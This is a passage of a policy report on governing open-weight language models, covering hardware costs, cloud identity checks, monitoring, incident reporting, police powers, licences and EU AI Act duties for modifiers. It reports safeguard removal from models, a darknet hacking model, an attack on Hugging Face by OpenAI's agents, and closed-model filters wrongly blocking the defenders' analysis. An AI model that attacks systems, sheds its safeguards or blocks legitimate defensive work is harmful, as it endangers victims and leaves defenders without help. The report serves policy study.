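When a copy runs on the user's own hardware, no company can see what it does, and the model doesn't even need an internet connection. Some criminals evidently value this. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (De Gregorio, 2025) mentions Xanthorox AI, a model that appeared on darknet forums in early 2025 and was built for hacking and for use on private machines.

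### How much hardware a copy needs

The size of a model determines how many people can run it without help from any company. A computer has to hold the weights in fast memory to answer at a useful speed. Users often store each weight in 4 bits, or half a byte, so they need about half as many bytes of memory as the model has weights.

Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. At 4 bits each, they take up about 1,400 gigabytes. Many accelerators, the specialised processors in AI data centres, have 80 gigabytes of memory, so K3 needs at least 18 of them. A model with 8 billion weights, also at 4 bits each, takes up about 4 gigabytes and fits on an ordinary laptop.

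| Model | Weights | Memory at 4 bits per weight | Smallest suitable hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | 4 GB | A laptop |
| Llama 3 70B | 70 billion | 35 GB | One 80 GB accelerator or a powerful home computer |
| gpt-oss-120b | About 120 billion | 60 GB | One 80 GB accelerator |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | 18 accelerators with 80 GB each |

These are minimum figures, because a model also needs memory for the text it is working on.

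RUSI estimates that K3 could run on eight of Nvidia's B300s, newer accelerators with more memory (288 gigabytes each, or about 2.3 terabytes in total). Buying the equipment would cost roughly £220,000 to £260,000, and renting it £31,000 to £34,000 a month, so the purchase price equals about six to eight months' rent, excluding electricity and staff. A criminal group that expects to use the model for a year therefore has a financial reason to buy the equipment, and would also avoid the cloud company's attention.

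Someone with a single project would probably rent from a cloud company. RUSI's monthly prices work out to about £45 an hour, or a little over £2,000 for a weekend. Many individuals could afford that, and the company would have only two days to notice anything wrong.

Controls applied through cloud companies can therefore work only for the largest models, and only for a limited time. If equipment prices halved every two years, a system that costs £240,000 today would cost £30,000 in six years. Small models are also improving, so a future laptop may be able to run a model as capable as K3 is now. Cloud companies may still catch careless people who rent machines for smaller models, but those people could run the same models at home.

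### Checking who rents the machines

One proposal for the largest models is to make cloud companies verify their customers' identities, as banks do when someone opens an account. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that cloud companies could act as intermediaries for regulators by keeping records of who uses large amounts of computing, verifying what customers do with it and cutting off those who break the rules. A regulator can supervise a limited number of cloud companies much more easily than everyone who might download a model.

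The US Commerce Department proposed a rule of this kind in January 2024. It would have required American cloud companies to verify the identities of foreign customers and to report those who trained large AI models that could help with serious cyberattacks. The department had not finalized the rule when the Biden administration left office a year later. President Trump then revoked the order that the reporting requirement was based on.

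The proposal was poorly suited to copied models anyway. It would have required reports on large training runs, but someone who downloads K3 has a model that Moonshot has already trained. Cloud companies would have had to check the identity of foreign customers who rented machines to run K3, but the checks would have established only who those customers were. American customers could have rented the same machines without any check under the rule.

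Identity checks would be more useful at an inference provider, because it can connect a name with a series of requests. The provider could also, for example, let a verified security team ask about malware while applying stricter filters to an anonymous account.

That kind of flexibility matters because strict filters can obstruct defenders. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that when Hugging Face investigated the attack on its servers by OpenAI's agents in July 2026, the safeguards of leading closed models misclassified its attempts to analyse the attack as an attack and blocked them. Hugging Face used open-weight models instead. If every provider had to apply the same strict filters, a security team without its own powerful hardware might have no suitable model to use.

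The most serious objection to closer monitoring is the loss of privacy. People ask models about illnesses, legal trouble and confidential business, and some choose open-weight models because they don't want a large AI company to see their questions. Removing names from the records may not be enough. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a study for NIST, cites a warning that the times and details of an AI agent's activities could reveal who was using it. Logs may also contain personal data that a company can't legally share without consent.

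Rao and colleagues based their study on three workshops with more than 250 participants and a review of 87 papers. Several participants complained about the cost of thorough monitoring. Suppose a provider handles 10 million requests a day and its filter wrongly flags one in every 1,000. Its staff would have to review about 10,000 false alarms a day. At five minutes each, that would take 833 hours, or more than 100 people working eight-hour shifts. The provider could review only the most alarming cases, but it would then miss some real misuse. A company that sells the same open-weight model as its competitors has little incentive to pay for this work unless they have to pay for it too.

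Identity checks would also miss many of the people they are meant to catch. A criminal group can use a front company or somebody else's identity, or rent machines in a country with laxer rules. Anthropic reported about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which shows how easily an organised group can get past ordinary registration. Stricter checks would make evasion slower and more expensive, and would leave better records for investigators. They would probably deter an impulsive individual more than a professional criminal.

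### Finding misuse that nobody is watching

Often, no one is monitoring the copy. Even companies that could monitor their customers don't always do so. One unnamed participant told Rao and colleagues that many organisations were not checking whether people used modified models to make child sexual abuse material. One person's view doesn't show how common the problem is.

Investigators can get some indirect evidence of what people may be doing with downloaded copies by studying the misuse of comparable closed services, as Tse and colleagues suggest. According to CBS News, Anthropic banned and reported accounts that had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. The company could then use what it learned to improve its safeguards. Other developers could test their models against the same kinds of requests before publishing the weights.

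A similar approach could help with fraud. In July 2026 OpenAI reported disrupting a scam network in Cambodia that used ChatGPT to run investment and romance scams and to impersonate law enforcement. Banks and police can expect other gangs to try the same schemes with private copies, and can warn the public without knowing which model a gang uses.

But the people who misuse closed services may not be typical of everyone who misuses AI. Someone who knows that a developer keeps records, and has the skill to avoid being recorded, will probably choose an open-weight model instead. Closed services may therefore reveal more about the methods of careless criminals than of careful ones. Developers also catch more users as their monitoring improves, so a rise in reported misuse doesn't necessarily mean that more people are misusing AI.

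Misuse of open-weight and closed models is difficult to compare. RUSI notes that most documented criminal activity has so far involved closed models. This may partly reflect what criminals prefer, since closed models have generally been more capable and need no special hardware. But a closed model's developer can identify misuse and publish a report about it, while a private copy of an open-weight model leaves no comparable record. The small number of documented cases involving open-weight models is therefore weak evidence that criminals rarely use them.

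Tse and colleagues also recommend monitoring the altered models that people publish. If a hosting platform suddenly fills with models for one kind of fraud, investigators know what to look for even if they can't see anyone using the models. This monitoring misses models that people don't publish.

### Reporting incidents

A running copy might also be detected through the harm it causes. If a hospital, a bank and a school each suffer an unusual cyberattack, they may not realise that the attacks are connected. An organisation that receives all three reports might notice that the attacks used similar code and warn others.

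Such reporting is not yet well organised for AI. According to the research that Rao and colleagues review, there is no central body to receive reports, and each existing database has its own criteria for what counts as an incident. Participants in the workshops were unsure where to report a model's behaviour as opposed to an ordinary security flaw. They also complained that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage. That favours dramatic cases over common ones, and journalists may never hear of a successful fraud.

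Companies often have reasons to keep quiet, since a report may damage their reputation, expose them to lawsuits or reveal business secrets. Individual victims have less to lose by reporting, but they usually have less information to report. Someone who receives a convincing fraudulent email can seldom tell whether a model wrote it, let alone which one. Individual reports also fail to reveal some widespread harms. Rao and colleagues cite harm that affects thousands of people but that no single person would notice.

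Even a good report is useful only if it reaches someone who understands it. A health agency might recognise a dangerous biological experiment but not a new kind of malware, and a cybersecurity agency might have the opposite problem. NTIA's *policy approaches* therefore says that monitoring these risks may require agencies with different expertise to work together.

Cybersecurity companies and government agencies already share information about attacks, and De Gregorio wants them to do so faster and across borders. Sharing helps even when no one can identify the model used in an attack, because if one company describes the malware it has found, others can search their own systems for it. Identifying the model would still be useful, since developers could learn which safeguards had failed, but De Gregorio considers it difficult to trace an attack to a particular open-weight model.

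Investigators can sometimes at least tell that an AI model was involved. RUSI cites a May 2026 Google report on criminals who were preparing to attack many targets and had a program that exploited a previously unknown software flaw. Google concluded with high confidence that AI had helped develop the program. That conclusion doesn't identify who ran the model, and finding that person is a job for the police.

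### What the police can do

RUSI argues that the UK should clarify how its investigatory powers apply to open-weight models before the use of these models in serious crime becomes routine. The main law, the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, governs how the police and intelligence services intercept communications, obtain records about them and hack into computers, which the Act calls equipment interference.

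If the suspect uses an inference provider, the police may want the company's records or its help with hacking a device. The Register (2017) explained that under the UK's Investigatory Powers Act 2016, only telecommunications operators have an enforceable duty to assist with an equipment interference warrant, with an exception for steps that are not reasonably practicable. The Act defines these operators very broadly, so they may include a company that exchanges messages with customers through an AI model. But Parliament passed the Act six years before ChatGPT appeared, and it would be better to settle whether it covers such companies before an urgent investigation depends on the answer. The company may also be abroad or have kept no logs.

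If the model is on the suspect's own computer, the police can seize the machine or hack it. Hacking might be the only way to see what someone is doing without alerting them. Computer Weekly's *Why the UK needs to rethink the Investigatory Powers Act* welcomes the formal system for authorising hacking, but criticises the lack of agreed procedures for doing it safely and reliably, like those that exist for examining the contents of computers and phones. A defendant could therefore dispute whether the police had collected the evidence properly, or had changed something on the machine in the process.

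According to the same article, many British court hearings focused on the legal status of evidence that French police obtained by hacking EncroChat, an encrypted phone network. British law generally keeps intercepted communications out of court, though stored messages may be admissible. Prosecutors might therefore be able to use a question from an inference provider's log, but not the same question if police had intercepted it on its way to the provider. The article argues that courts should be able to hear both kinds of evidence.

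Clearer law would help the police investigate a known suspect, but it wouldn't help them identify new suspects. They could look for unknown private copies only by searching large numbers of people's computers, which would be extremely intrusive and would mostly turn up legal software used for ordinary purposes. The police will usually need a victim's complaint, a suspicious purchase or a tip-off before their powers are useful.

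### Checks at the point of harm

In January 2026 a member of the British Parliament asked how the government could stop the release of an AI model that might help people build weapons of mass destruction. The technology minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that AI should be regulated at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). That is hard when the model runs on a private computer. But most serious crimes also require something outside the computer, which another organisation may be able to refuse to provide.

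Biological weapons are the clearest example. Someone who wants to make a dangerous virus or toxin may need to order DNA from a company. The company can compare the requested sequence with those of known threats and ask the customer to explain any match. This works whether the customer got the idea from an altered copy, a closed model or a textbook. Tse and colleagues include mandatory screening of DNA orders among the measures that make a society more resilient to AI.

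The checks depend on the quality of the software and the list of known threats. In a 2025 study in *Science*, Wittmann and colleagues, a team led by Microsoft researchers, tested several screening programs on dangerous proteins that the team had redesigned with AI tools. Some programs missed many of the new versions. After an update, the programs detected on average about 97 per cent of those that seemed most likely to work. The team did not make any of the proteins, so the study doesn't show how many would have been dangerous. But it shows that developers of screening software can respond to a new threat and distribute an improvement to the companies that use it, which is impossible with the weights of a copied model.

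Better screening software doesn't help if a company doesn't screen its orders. If screening is voluntary or varies between countries, a customer turned away by one company can try another. Some laboratories can also make DNA themselves. Screening doesn't help against weapons that don't require made-to-order DNA, so it complements the tests before release instead of replacing them.

Banks can do something similar against fraud. However convincing a scam network's messages are, the victim usually still has to send money. A bank can delay an unusual payment and warn the customer without knowing anything about the messages. This will catch some frauds but also hold up legitimate payments, and a victim who trusts the scammer may insist on paying.

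A similar check is harder to find for abusive images, because producing one is itself a harm and needs nobody else's cooperation. Online services can help limit the spread of known illegal images by comparing uploads with a list of their hashes, but a newly generated image won't be on the list until someone has found and reported it.

For cyberattacks, the equivalent measure is to repair the flaws that attackers exploit. Once a customer installs a software update that fixes a flaw, an attack that relies on that flaw will fail, whichever model helped to write it. Unlike a safeguard in the weights, the repair is on the defender's computer, where the attacker can't simply remove it.

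In a July 2026 letter, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, argued that open-weight models help with this work. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, rejected the idea that open weights make it easier to develop safeguards and thought the opposite at least as likely, according to CBS News.

Both sides have commercial interests in the argument. The companies' claim is persuasive for a large software firm with engineers who can check a model's findings and write fixes, but less so for a small organisation. De Gregorio warns that AI tools for detecting attacks can overwhelm security teams with false alarms. A model that reports hundreds of possible flaws could overwhelm them too.

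Flaws must also be repaired once they are found, which can take weeks. Verizon's *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report* examined flaws in devices that connect an organisation's network to the internet. Organisations fully repaired only about 54 per cent of these flaws during the year, taking a median of 32 days. If a model can turn a newly announced flaw into a working attack within a day, an organisation that takes 32 days to install the repair is exposed for a month.

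AI can shorten some of this delay by writing and testing the repair. But a hospital may have to wait until it can safely take a machine out of service, and a small business may not know it owns the affected device. Some manufacturers no longer provide updates for old equipment, so its owners have to replace it or disconnect it from the internet.

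## Do licences bind the people who receive a copy?

Hosting platforms, inference providers and cloud companies can act only on models they hold or run. A licence is supposed to reach further. Through it, the developer lets people use a model on certain conditions, which can include passing those conditions on with every copy and derivative. If this worked, the developer could sue someone who misused a third-generation derivative, even if they had never dealt with each other.

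Most popular open-weight models come with a permissive software licence such as MIT or Apache 2.0. These licences let anyone use, change and redistribute the model for any purpose, as long as they pass on the licence text and the notices naming the copyright holder. The Open Source Initiative, which approves open-source licences, does not accept a licence that excludes a field of activity, so a developer that wants to ban weapons work needs a licence without that approval.

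Responsible-AI licences, such as the OpenRAIL family, forbid certain uses and require anyone who redistributes the model to impose the same restrictions. For example, the version that came with the image model Stable Diffusion forbids using the model to give medical advice.

Other developers put their restrictions in an acceptable-use policy, which they make binding by including it in a licence or terms of service (Klyman, 2024, *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*). Meta includes Llama's policy in the licence, so a breach can end the user's permission, and Google links Gemma's to its terms of use. Klyman found 127 different restrictions in the policies of 30 developers. The most common were on misinformation and harassment, each explicitly banned in 26 policies. Only 21 policies explicitly mentioned harm to children, though a general ban on illegal use would cover much of it.

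*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. It found permissive licences on 61.4 per cent and licences with a use policy on 17.8 per cent. Another 3.4 per cent were Gemma models, which have a separate policy. Alibaba's Qwen models made up 19.2 per cent of the 500. Alibaba has published a usage policy for Qwen, but it releases most of the models under Apache 2.0 and their model cards don't mention the policy. Chae and colleagues argue that the broad permission in Apache 2.0 often overrides such a policy. Someone who breaks Qwen's policy may therefore still have a valid licence.

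### Does copyright cover the weights?

Copyright matters here because it binds people who have never agreed to anything, whereas a contract generally binds only the people who made it. Anyone who copies a protected work without permission infringes the owner's rights.

In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, Henderson and Lemley (2024) argue that American copyright law probably doesn't protect weights. The law requires a human author. Developers choose the data and the training method, but an automated process sets the billions of numbers that make up the weights. The US Copyright Office compares someone who prompts an image model to a customer instructing an artist, and Henderson and Lemley think the comparison fits training at least as well. American copyright also excludes procedures and methods of operation, and weights are in effect a procedure for turning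 a question into an answer.

A developer could argue that copyright protects model weights because it protects ordinary software in machine-readable form, which is also a string of numbers. Henderson and Lemley answer that machine-readable software is a translation of code that a person wrote, whereas nobody wrote the weights.

They also consider two indirect ways a developer might rely on copyright. The first is to claim copyright in its selection of training data, but a selection that amounts to most of the public internet shows little creativity. The second is to rely on copyright in the software released with the model, which the developer probably does own, but users can run the weights with other software. Chae and colleagues agree that copyright in weights is unlikely, but note that no court has settled the question.

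Even a developer that won this argument might not be able to enforce its use restrictions through copyright. American courts distinguish between conditions on the permission to copy and other promises in a licence. A developer can sue for infringement if a user breaks a condition, but may have only a contract claim if the user breaks some other promise. A ban on harassing people has little to do with copying, so a court might well treat it as an ordinary promise.

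### Who has agreed to the terms?

A contract claim requires some form of agreement. Someone who downloads Llama from Meta's official page must click to accept the licence, and American courts usually enforce terms that users had a reasonable chance to notice. But many people get models elsewhere. Henderson and Lemley found a website that offered Stable Diffusion without showing any terms, and they report that people regularly upload copies with the licence changed or missing. Someone who downloads such a copy may never learn that the original had restrictions.

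Courts may also refuse to enforce a contract that tries to recreate copyright where none exists. In 1996 a federal appeals court held that a simple contract between two parties could restrict the use of material regardless of copyright, and many courts have followed it. Others have recently become more sceptical, so the result may depend on where the developer sues. Courts are probably more likely to enforce restrictions on misuse than a ban on training competing models, because forbidding fraud, for example, is less like the control over copying that copyright gives. Henderson and Lemley accept that courts might enforce some narrow restrictions of this kind.

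It also matters who can sue. If a modifier accepts Meta's licence and then uploads a derivative without the licence, Meta has a contract with the modifier but not with the people who download the derivative. The modifier may be anonymous and has no reason to sue those people. A woman whose face appears in a pornographic deepfake has the strongest reason to sue, but she was not a party to the licence, and outsiders can usually enforce a contract only if the parties meant to give them that right.

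As of December 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had sued to enforce its responsible-use terms, despite clear evidence of misuse. They don't think cost explains this, since some developers are among the largest companies in the world. But a developer that sued would risk a ruling that its licence was worthless, and would draw attention to what people do with its model.

Meta's attempt to remove unofficial copies of Llama in March 2023 came closest to enforcement. Meta sent takedown requests under American copyright law, but gave up as the copies multiplied and people began to contest the requests. In August 2024 San Francisco's city attorney sued companies that had used altered open models to make sexual images of people without their consent. The suit relied on California's law against unfair business practices, so the city did not need to be a party to any licence.

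### How the terms get lost

Even a well-meaning recipient can follow use restrictions only if they are still attached to the model. Two audits examined how often licence information stays with models when people reuse them.

The first study examined permissive licences, which impose the easiest duty to fulfil, that of keeping a short text with the files. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026), by Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, linked datasets and models on Hugging Face to applications on GitHub in 124,278 chains, each running from a dataset through a model to an application. In 28,724 of these, all three parts carried a permissive label. The researchers then scanned the repositories for the full licence text and a copyright notice.

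Of the 4,077 models in the permissive chains, 95.8 per cent lacked the licence text, and only 3.2 per cent had both the text and a notice. The figure for the applications was 74.2 per cent. Well-known organisations did no better than hobbyists. Of 462 datasets and models from 15 prominent organisations, including Google, Meta and Microsoft, seven had both the text and a notice.

Jewitt and colleagues also followed the few models that had complete documents into the applications that used them. The application kept the model's copyright notice in only 121 of 2,104 cases, or 5.75 per cent.

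The test was strict. A model card that only names the Apache licence would fail it, although most readers would understand the reference. The test also covered only models whose makers had disclosed enough to link them to a dataset. But a licence can't easily pass on a long list of forbidden uses if people don't copy even the standard text.

Jewitt and colleagues warn that somebody who reuses a model without the required notices may be infringing copyright. If Henderson and Lemley are right about weights, that risk is smaller than it seems, at least for the weights, because the legal weakness that makes it hard to sue a fraudster would also protect a start-up that carelessly omits the notices.

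Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, collected information on 2,142,823 Hugging Face repositories in October 2025 and identified about a million links between models and their derivatives. They then took 1,916 original models with visible use restrictions and checked the licences of 133,812 models descended from them.

The share of descendant models with visible restrictions halved about every 1.31 generations. At that rate, about a fifth would still have them after three generations. The restrictions were identified by software, whose results matched careful checks for 95 per cent of a sample of 200 licences.

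A missing restriction does not prove that the modifier broke the law or that the restriction no longer applies. Xu and colleagues therefore also asked how often an outsider could work out a model's status from public information. They treated the status as undecidable if the model or one of its ancestors had no recognisable licence, or if a merger had combined conflicting licences without explanation. By the seventh generation, outsiders could determine the status of only 9 per cent of models. The researchers call this generation the "governance horizon" because it is the first where the share falls below 20 per cent.

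The share had already fallen to 38 per cent after one generation. It recovered somewhat over the next few generations, then fell again. Since most derivatives are only a few generations from their source, the early losses affect far more models than the seven-generation horizon does.

Licence restrictions persist better in ordinary software than in AI models, though the comparison is rough because the measures differ. Xu and colleagues traced strict open-source licences through PyPI, a large collection of Python packages. On a scale where 1 is strictest, the average fell from 1.00 to 0.53 after one step and 0.42 after two, then roughly levelled off. The difference is probably because a Python package names the other packages it needs, which remain available with their own licences, whereas a derivative model contains altered weights and fine-tuning does not copy the original's licence.

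### What licences still achieve

A licence can influence people who want to obey it. A bank that builds a product on Llama has assets to lose, lawyers who read the terms and customers who may ask about them. It will probably comply even if its lawyers doubt that Meta would win in court. There is some evidence that terms can affect behaviour even when it is doubtful that a court would enforce them. When the image company Midjourney threatened in its terms to pursue users who infringed copyright, researchers studying its model complained that this discouraged their work, and the company removed the threat.

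This influence falls mostly on honest users. A hospital may avoid a model whose licence forbids medical advice, while a scammer ignores the ban on fraud. Some restrictions have more to do with competition than safety. Llama 2's licence, for instance, prohibited using the model's answers to improve other companies' language models. Meta later dropped that rule but required developers of derivatives to begin their models' names with "Llama", which at least makes compliant derivatives easier to trace.

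Licences also give a hosting platform a reason to remove a model without having to decide whether it is dangerous, as Hugging Face did with the imitation of Xi Jinping's voice. A licence is also a public record of what the developer considers unacceptable, which makes it harder for a modifier to claim ignorance. That might matter in a later dispute over negligence, even if nobody can enforce the licence.

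### Putting the duties in the model card

Chae and colleagues want to make the terms harder to lose by combining the model card, the use policy and the licence. Their proposed safety card would list a model's ancestors, including models that supplied training data or feedback. It would also describe how the developer trained its safeguards, how the model responded to harmful requests and what nobody had tested. Anyone who published a derivative would have to update or replace the card, because the original's test results might not apply to the derivative.

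The proposal also includes a revised Apache licence, because a model card is not a contract. It would attach Meta's Llama 4 use policy and let the developer withdraw permission from anyone who seriously broke that policy. People who redistributed the model would have to include the licence, keep the relevant notices in the model card and say in the card if they had changed the model.

The model card is a sensible place for licence information. Jewitt and colleagues found that 97 per cent of the datasets and models with licence information had it on the description page, and only 3 per cent had it in a separate licence file. All but two of the 500 popular models had a card of some kind. But less official copies may lack a usable card, as did most of the archived image models that Wang and colleagues examined.

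The proposal's greater difficulty is that it still depends on each modifier copying the terms. Permissive licences already require people to keep notices, and most of the applications that Jewitt and colleagues followed did not. A longer card could reduce compliance further. Chae and colleagues acknowledge that too many disclosures can be counterproductive, but their template runs to several pages.

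Hosting platforms could fill in some of the missing licence terms. Xu and colleagues simulated a rule under which the platform gives an unlabelled derivative the licence terms of its ancestors. When the rule covered fewer than half of the unlabelled models, the horizon stayed at seven generations. Many of these models had no ancestor with a recognisable licence, so they had no terms to inherit.

The researchers then simulated a rule that every model must have a declared status, with the platform treating a model as restricted if it could find no licence for the model to inherit. Applying the rule to half of the unlabelled models moved the average horizon to 8.5 generations, and applying it to three quarters moved it to 19.8. This suggests that a compulsory declaration would work better than the voluntary safety card, at least on a platform willing to enforce it.

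But the simulation measures only whether a status is visible. Labelling an abandoned model "restricted" does not create a contract between the platform and the people who download the model, and may put restrictions on a model whose maker wanted none. Xu and colleagues would also like platforms to keep their own records of each model's ancestry, so that the information does not depend on what modifiers disclose. These records would help with models on the platform, but not with a renamed copy whose uploader conceals its origin, unless a provenance test identified it.

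The revised licence doesn't resolve the legal doubts either. It replaces references to copyright with the broader phrase "intellectual property or other rights", but a developer can't license a right it doesn't have. Chae and colleagues accept that lawsuits will often be impractical. They suggest making people acknowledge the terms before downloading a model, encouraging users to report violations, and having platforms demote or remove models that people repeatedly misuse. These measures could work without a court, but they rely on hosting platforms, and Hugging Face has enforced even its own rules unevenly.

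California has tried to back licence terms with a statute. Its AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024, requires certain developers to make licensees preserve a system's ability to mark what it generates. If a developer learns that a licensee has removed that ability, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee must stop using the system. The licensee is then bound to stop by law as well as by contract, but still has the files. Henderson and Lemley would go further and have legislatures prohibit harmful uses directly, to bind everyone who has a copy, including people who never saw a licence.

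## Which duties does regulation place on developers, modifiers and hosts?

Some laws already place duties directly on those who train, alter or distribute models. The European Union's AI Act has some of the most comprehensive rules for the models themselves. These rules also apply to foreign developers who supply a model on the EU market.

### The EU's rules for developers

Most of these rules apply to the provider, the person or organisation that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the provider is the developer that uploads weights to a public repository, not the platform that stores them. The guidelines don't bind the courts, but the Commission, which enforces the rules for models, will base its decisions on them.

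The Act covers general-purpose models, which can do many tasks. Its safety duties apply only to models with "systemic risk", broadly the most advanced ones. A model is presumed to have systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if its abilities or impact match those of the most advanced models.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* sets out the duties and the exemption for open-source models:

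| Duty | Ordinary model | Ordinary model, open-source | Model with systemic risk, open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Give information to companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
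| Evaluate the model, including by simulated attack, and reduce systemic risks | No | No | Yes |
| Report serious incidents and protect the model from theft | No | No | Yes |

The exemption spares developers only paperwork. Below the systemic-risk threshold, these rules don't require developers to test their models for misuse, whether or not they publish the weights.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which the company put through worst-case tests, may fall into that category. Its model card reports 2.1 million hours of training on Nvidia H100 processors. One of the Commission's methods for estimating training computation multiplies processor time by the processors' top speed and by the share of that speed they reach. The Commission's example figures for H100s (a top speed of 989 trillion operations a second, with 50 per cent of it reached) give about 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations for gpt-oss-120b, a little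 over a third of the threshold. The true figure may be higher, because the Commission also counts the computing used to generate private training data.

The computing used to train a larger model does not count towards the threshold for a model distilled from it. The distilled model may therefore have much of the larger model's ability and still be below the threshold, unless the Commission designates it.

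To qualify for the open-source exemption, a developer must charge nothing for the model, publish its weights with information about its design and use, and let anyone use, change and redistribute it. A licence that requires very large companies to obtain separate permission doesn't qualify. This seems to rule out Meta's Llama licence, which requires this of companies with more than 700 million monthly users. However, the European Commission lets exempt developers verify users' identities before a download and place proportionate bans on uses that would seriously endanger public safety, security or fundamental rights.

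Some of the duties for systemic-risk models make little sense after an open release. Protecting the weights from theft is pointless once anyone can download them, and a developer can report only the incidents it hears about. Developers can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the Act. According to *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), the code recognises that misuse of open-weight models is hard to monitor and encourages developers to concentrate on documentation, pre-release safeguards and warnings to companies that build on the models.

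Theft matters more when the developer meant to keep the weights private. The Commission's AI Office, which supervises the rules for models, treats the theft of a systemic-risk model's weights as a serious incident that the developer must report. If the developer noticed the theft, the authorities would at least know that copies were in circulation.

### What a recall could mean

Under *Article 93*, the European Commission can ask a provider to restrict the supply of a model, withdraw it or recall it. The AI Office may first discuss the problem with the provider. If the provider of a systemic-risk model offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make that offer binding.

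The Act's *Article 3*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems, such as a finished chatbot, rather than for models. Withdrawing a system means trying to prevent its further supply, and recalling it means trying to have it returned, taken out of service or disabled. If the same meanings apply to models, the developer of a closed model can comply by switching it off.

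To withdraw an open-weight model, its developer could delete the official repository, stop offering the model through its own service and ask other platforms to remove their copies. To recall it, the developer could also warn known business users and publish a corrected version. But the developer couldn't disable the copies on other people's machines, and Article 93 gives the Commission no power over the people who hold them. Because the definition of a recall covers any measure "aiming" to take a system out of service, a developer might comply fully while thousands of copies kept running. It is unclear whether the Commission would accept this.

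A recall could still persuade law-abiding companies to replace the model and might lead inference providers to stop offering it. National authorities may be able to act against businesses that put a copy into a product. For example, the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #103* describes a Polish bill that would let a new regulator order companies to withdraw AI systems that break the rules. These measures do not affect people who run a copy privately.

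The Commission therefore has the most influence before the weights are public. A developer must notify it within two weeks of learning that a model has met or will meet the 10²⁵ threshold, which may happen well before release. The AI Office also encourages developers to cooperate with it informally during training, but the Act doesn't require them to get the Office's approval before publishing a model.

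### When a modifier becomes a provider

The Act doesn't specify when someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of the modified version. According to the European Commission, this happens only if the change significantly affects the range of tasks the model can do, its capabilities or its systemic risk. The Commission's rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model.

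Suppose a developer trained a model with 100 billion weights using 3 × 10²⁵ operations. The threshold for modifiers is then 10²⁵. For many large language models, the Commission estimates the computing with a simple formula:

operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

Fine-tuning this model on 100 million tokens would take about 6 × 10¹⁹ operations, or about 1/170,000 of the threshold. The modifier would have to train the model on about 17 trillion tokens to reach the threshold. At the H100 speed used above and $3 per processor-hour, the fine-tuning would cost about $100, and reaching the threshold would cost about $17 million.

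Removing safeguards usually falls at the low-compute end of this range. The Financial Times, for example, did it to Llama 3.3 in ten minutes. In *Deep Ignorance*, even 10,000 steps of fine-tuning meant to restore missing knowledge took only about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations by the same formula. A modifier can therefore make a model much more dangerous while using far less compute than the threshold.

The Commission chose a high threshold partly to avoid burdening everyone who adapts a model, and it acknowledges that few modifications may currently meet it. A modification that uses this much computing probably does change the model significantly, as the Commission expects, but one that uses far less can too. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) cites a study by Davidson and colleagues of techniques for improving finished models. Most of the techniques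 raised test scores by more than a fivefold increase in training computing would have. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 per cent as much as the original training, so it would be far below the Commission's threshold of a third.

The threshold is only indicative, and the Commission promises to assess each case individually. It could argue that removing a model's safeguards significantly changes its systemic risk, even if this takes little computing. But the Commission states in its FAQ that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when they use more than a third of the computing used to train the original model. A company that relied on this statement could reasonably object if the Commission later took a stricter view.

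Abliteration.ai, for example, sells access to models without refusals. If it offered its version of GLM-5.3 in the EU, it would probably not become the model's provider, because removing refusals takes so little computing. It could still have duties as the provider of an AI system, but these would not include evaluating the altered model for systemic risk.

When someone merges two models' weights, the European Commission adds up the computing used to train both. A merger of two models trained with 6 × 10²⁴ operations each would count as 1.2 × 10²⁵, above the systemic-risk threshold, although merging itself takes hardly any computing. If the second model's training counts as part of the modification, someone who merges two harmless models might become a provider while someone who removes a model's refusals does not, which the Commission probably didn't intend. A hobbyist might be exempt anyway,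 since the Act applies to models supplied in the course of a commercial activity.

A modifier who crosses the threshold generally has to document only the changes and the new training data. If the original model had systemic risk, the modifier must also notify the Commission and take on the full safety duties.

When a modification falls below the threshold, the original developer remains the only provider. The Commission justifies the rule for large modifications by saying that the original developer can't reasonably foresee how such changes will affect a model's systemic risk. This suggests that the developer should foresee the effects of smaller modifications, including the removal of safeguards with little compute, and consider them in its own risk assessment. This is a good argument for worst-case testing of systemic-risk models. But the modifier has no duty under these rules to make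 an altered copy safe.

### Should modifiers have duties of their own?

Williams and colleagues compare three ways to deal with this gap, which governments could also combine.

Governments could regulate modifiers directly. A regulator could then act against anyone who made a model more dangerous, and honest modifiers would know their legal duties. Even a simple register would let the authorities see who was changing powerful models. But regulating modifiers would be difficult because there are so many of them. When Williams and colleagues wrote, Hugging Face reportedly hosted more than 900,000 models, many of them apparently derivatives. A Microsoft service that lets customers modify OpenAI's models grew from over 1,000 organisations to over 18,000 during 2023. Compliance would cost small companies proportionately more, and some might ignore the rules or give up. A modifier may also weaken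 a safeguard without realising it.

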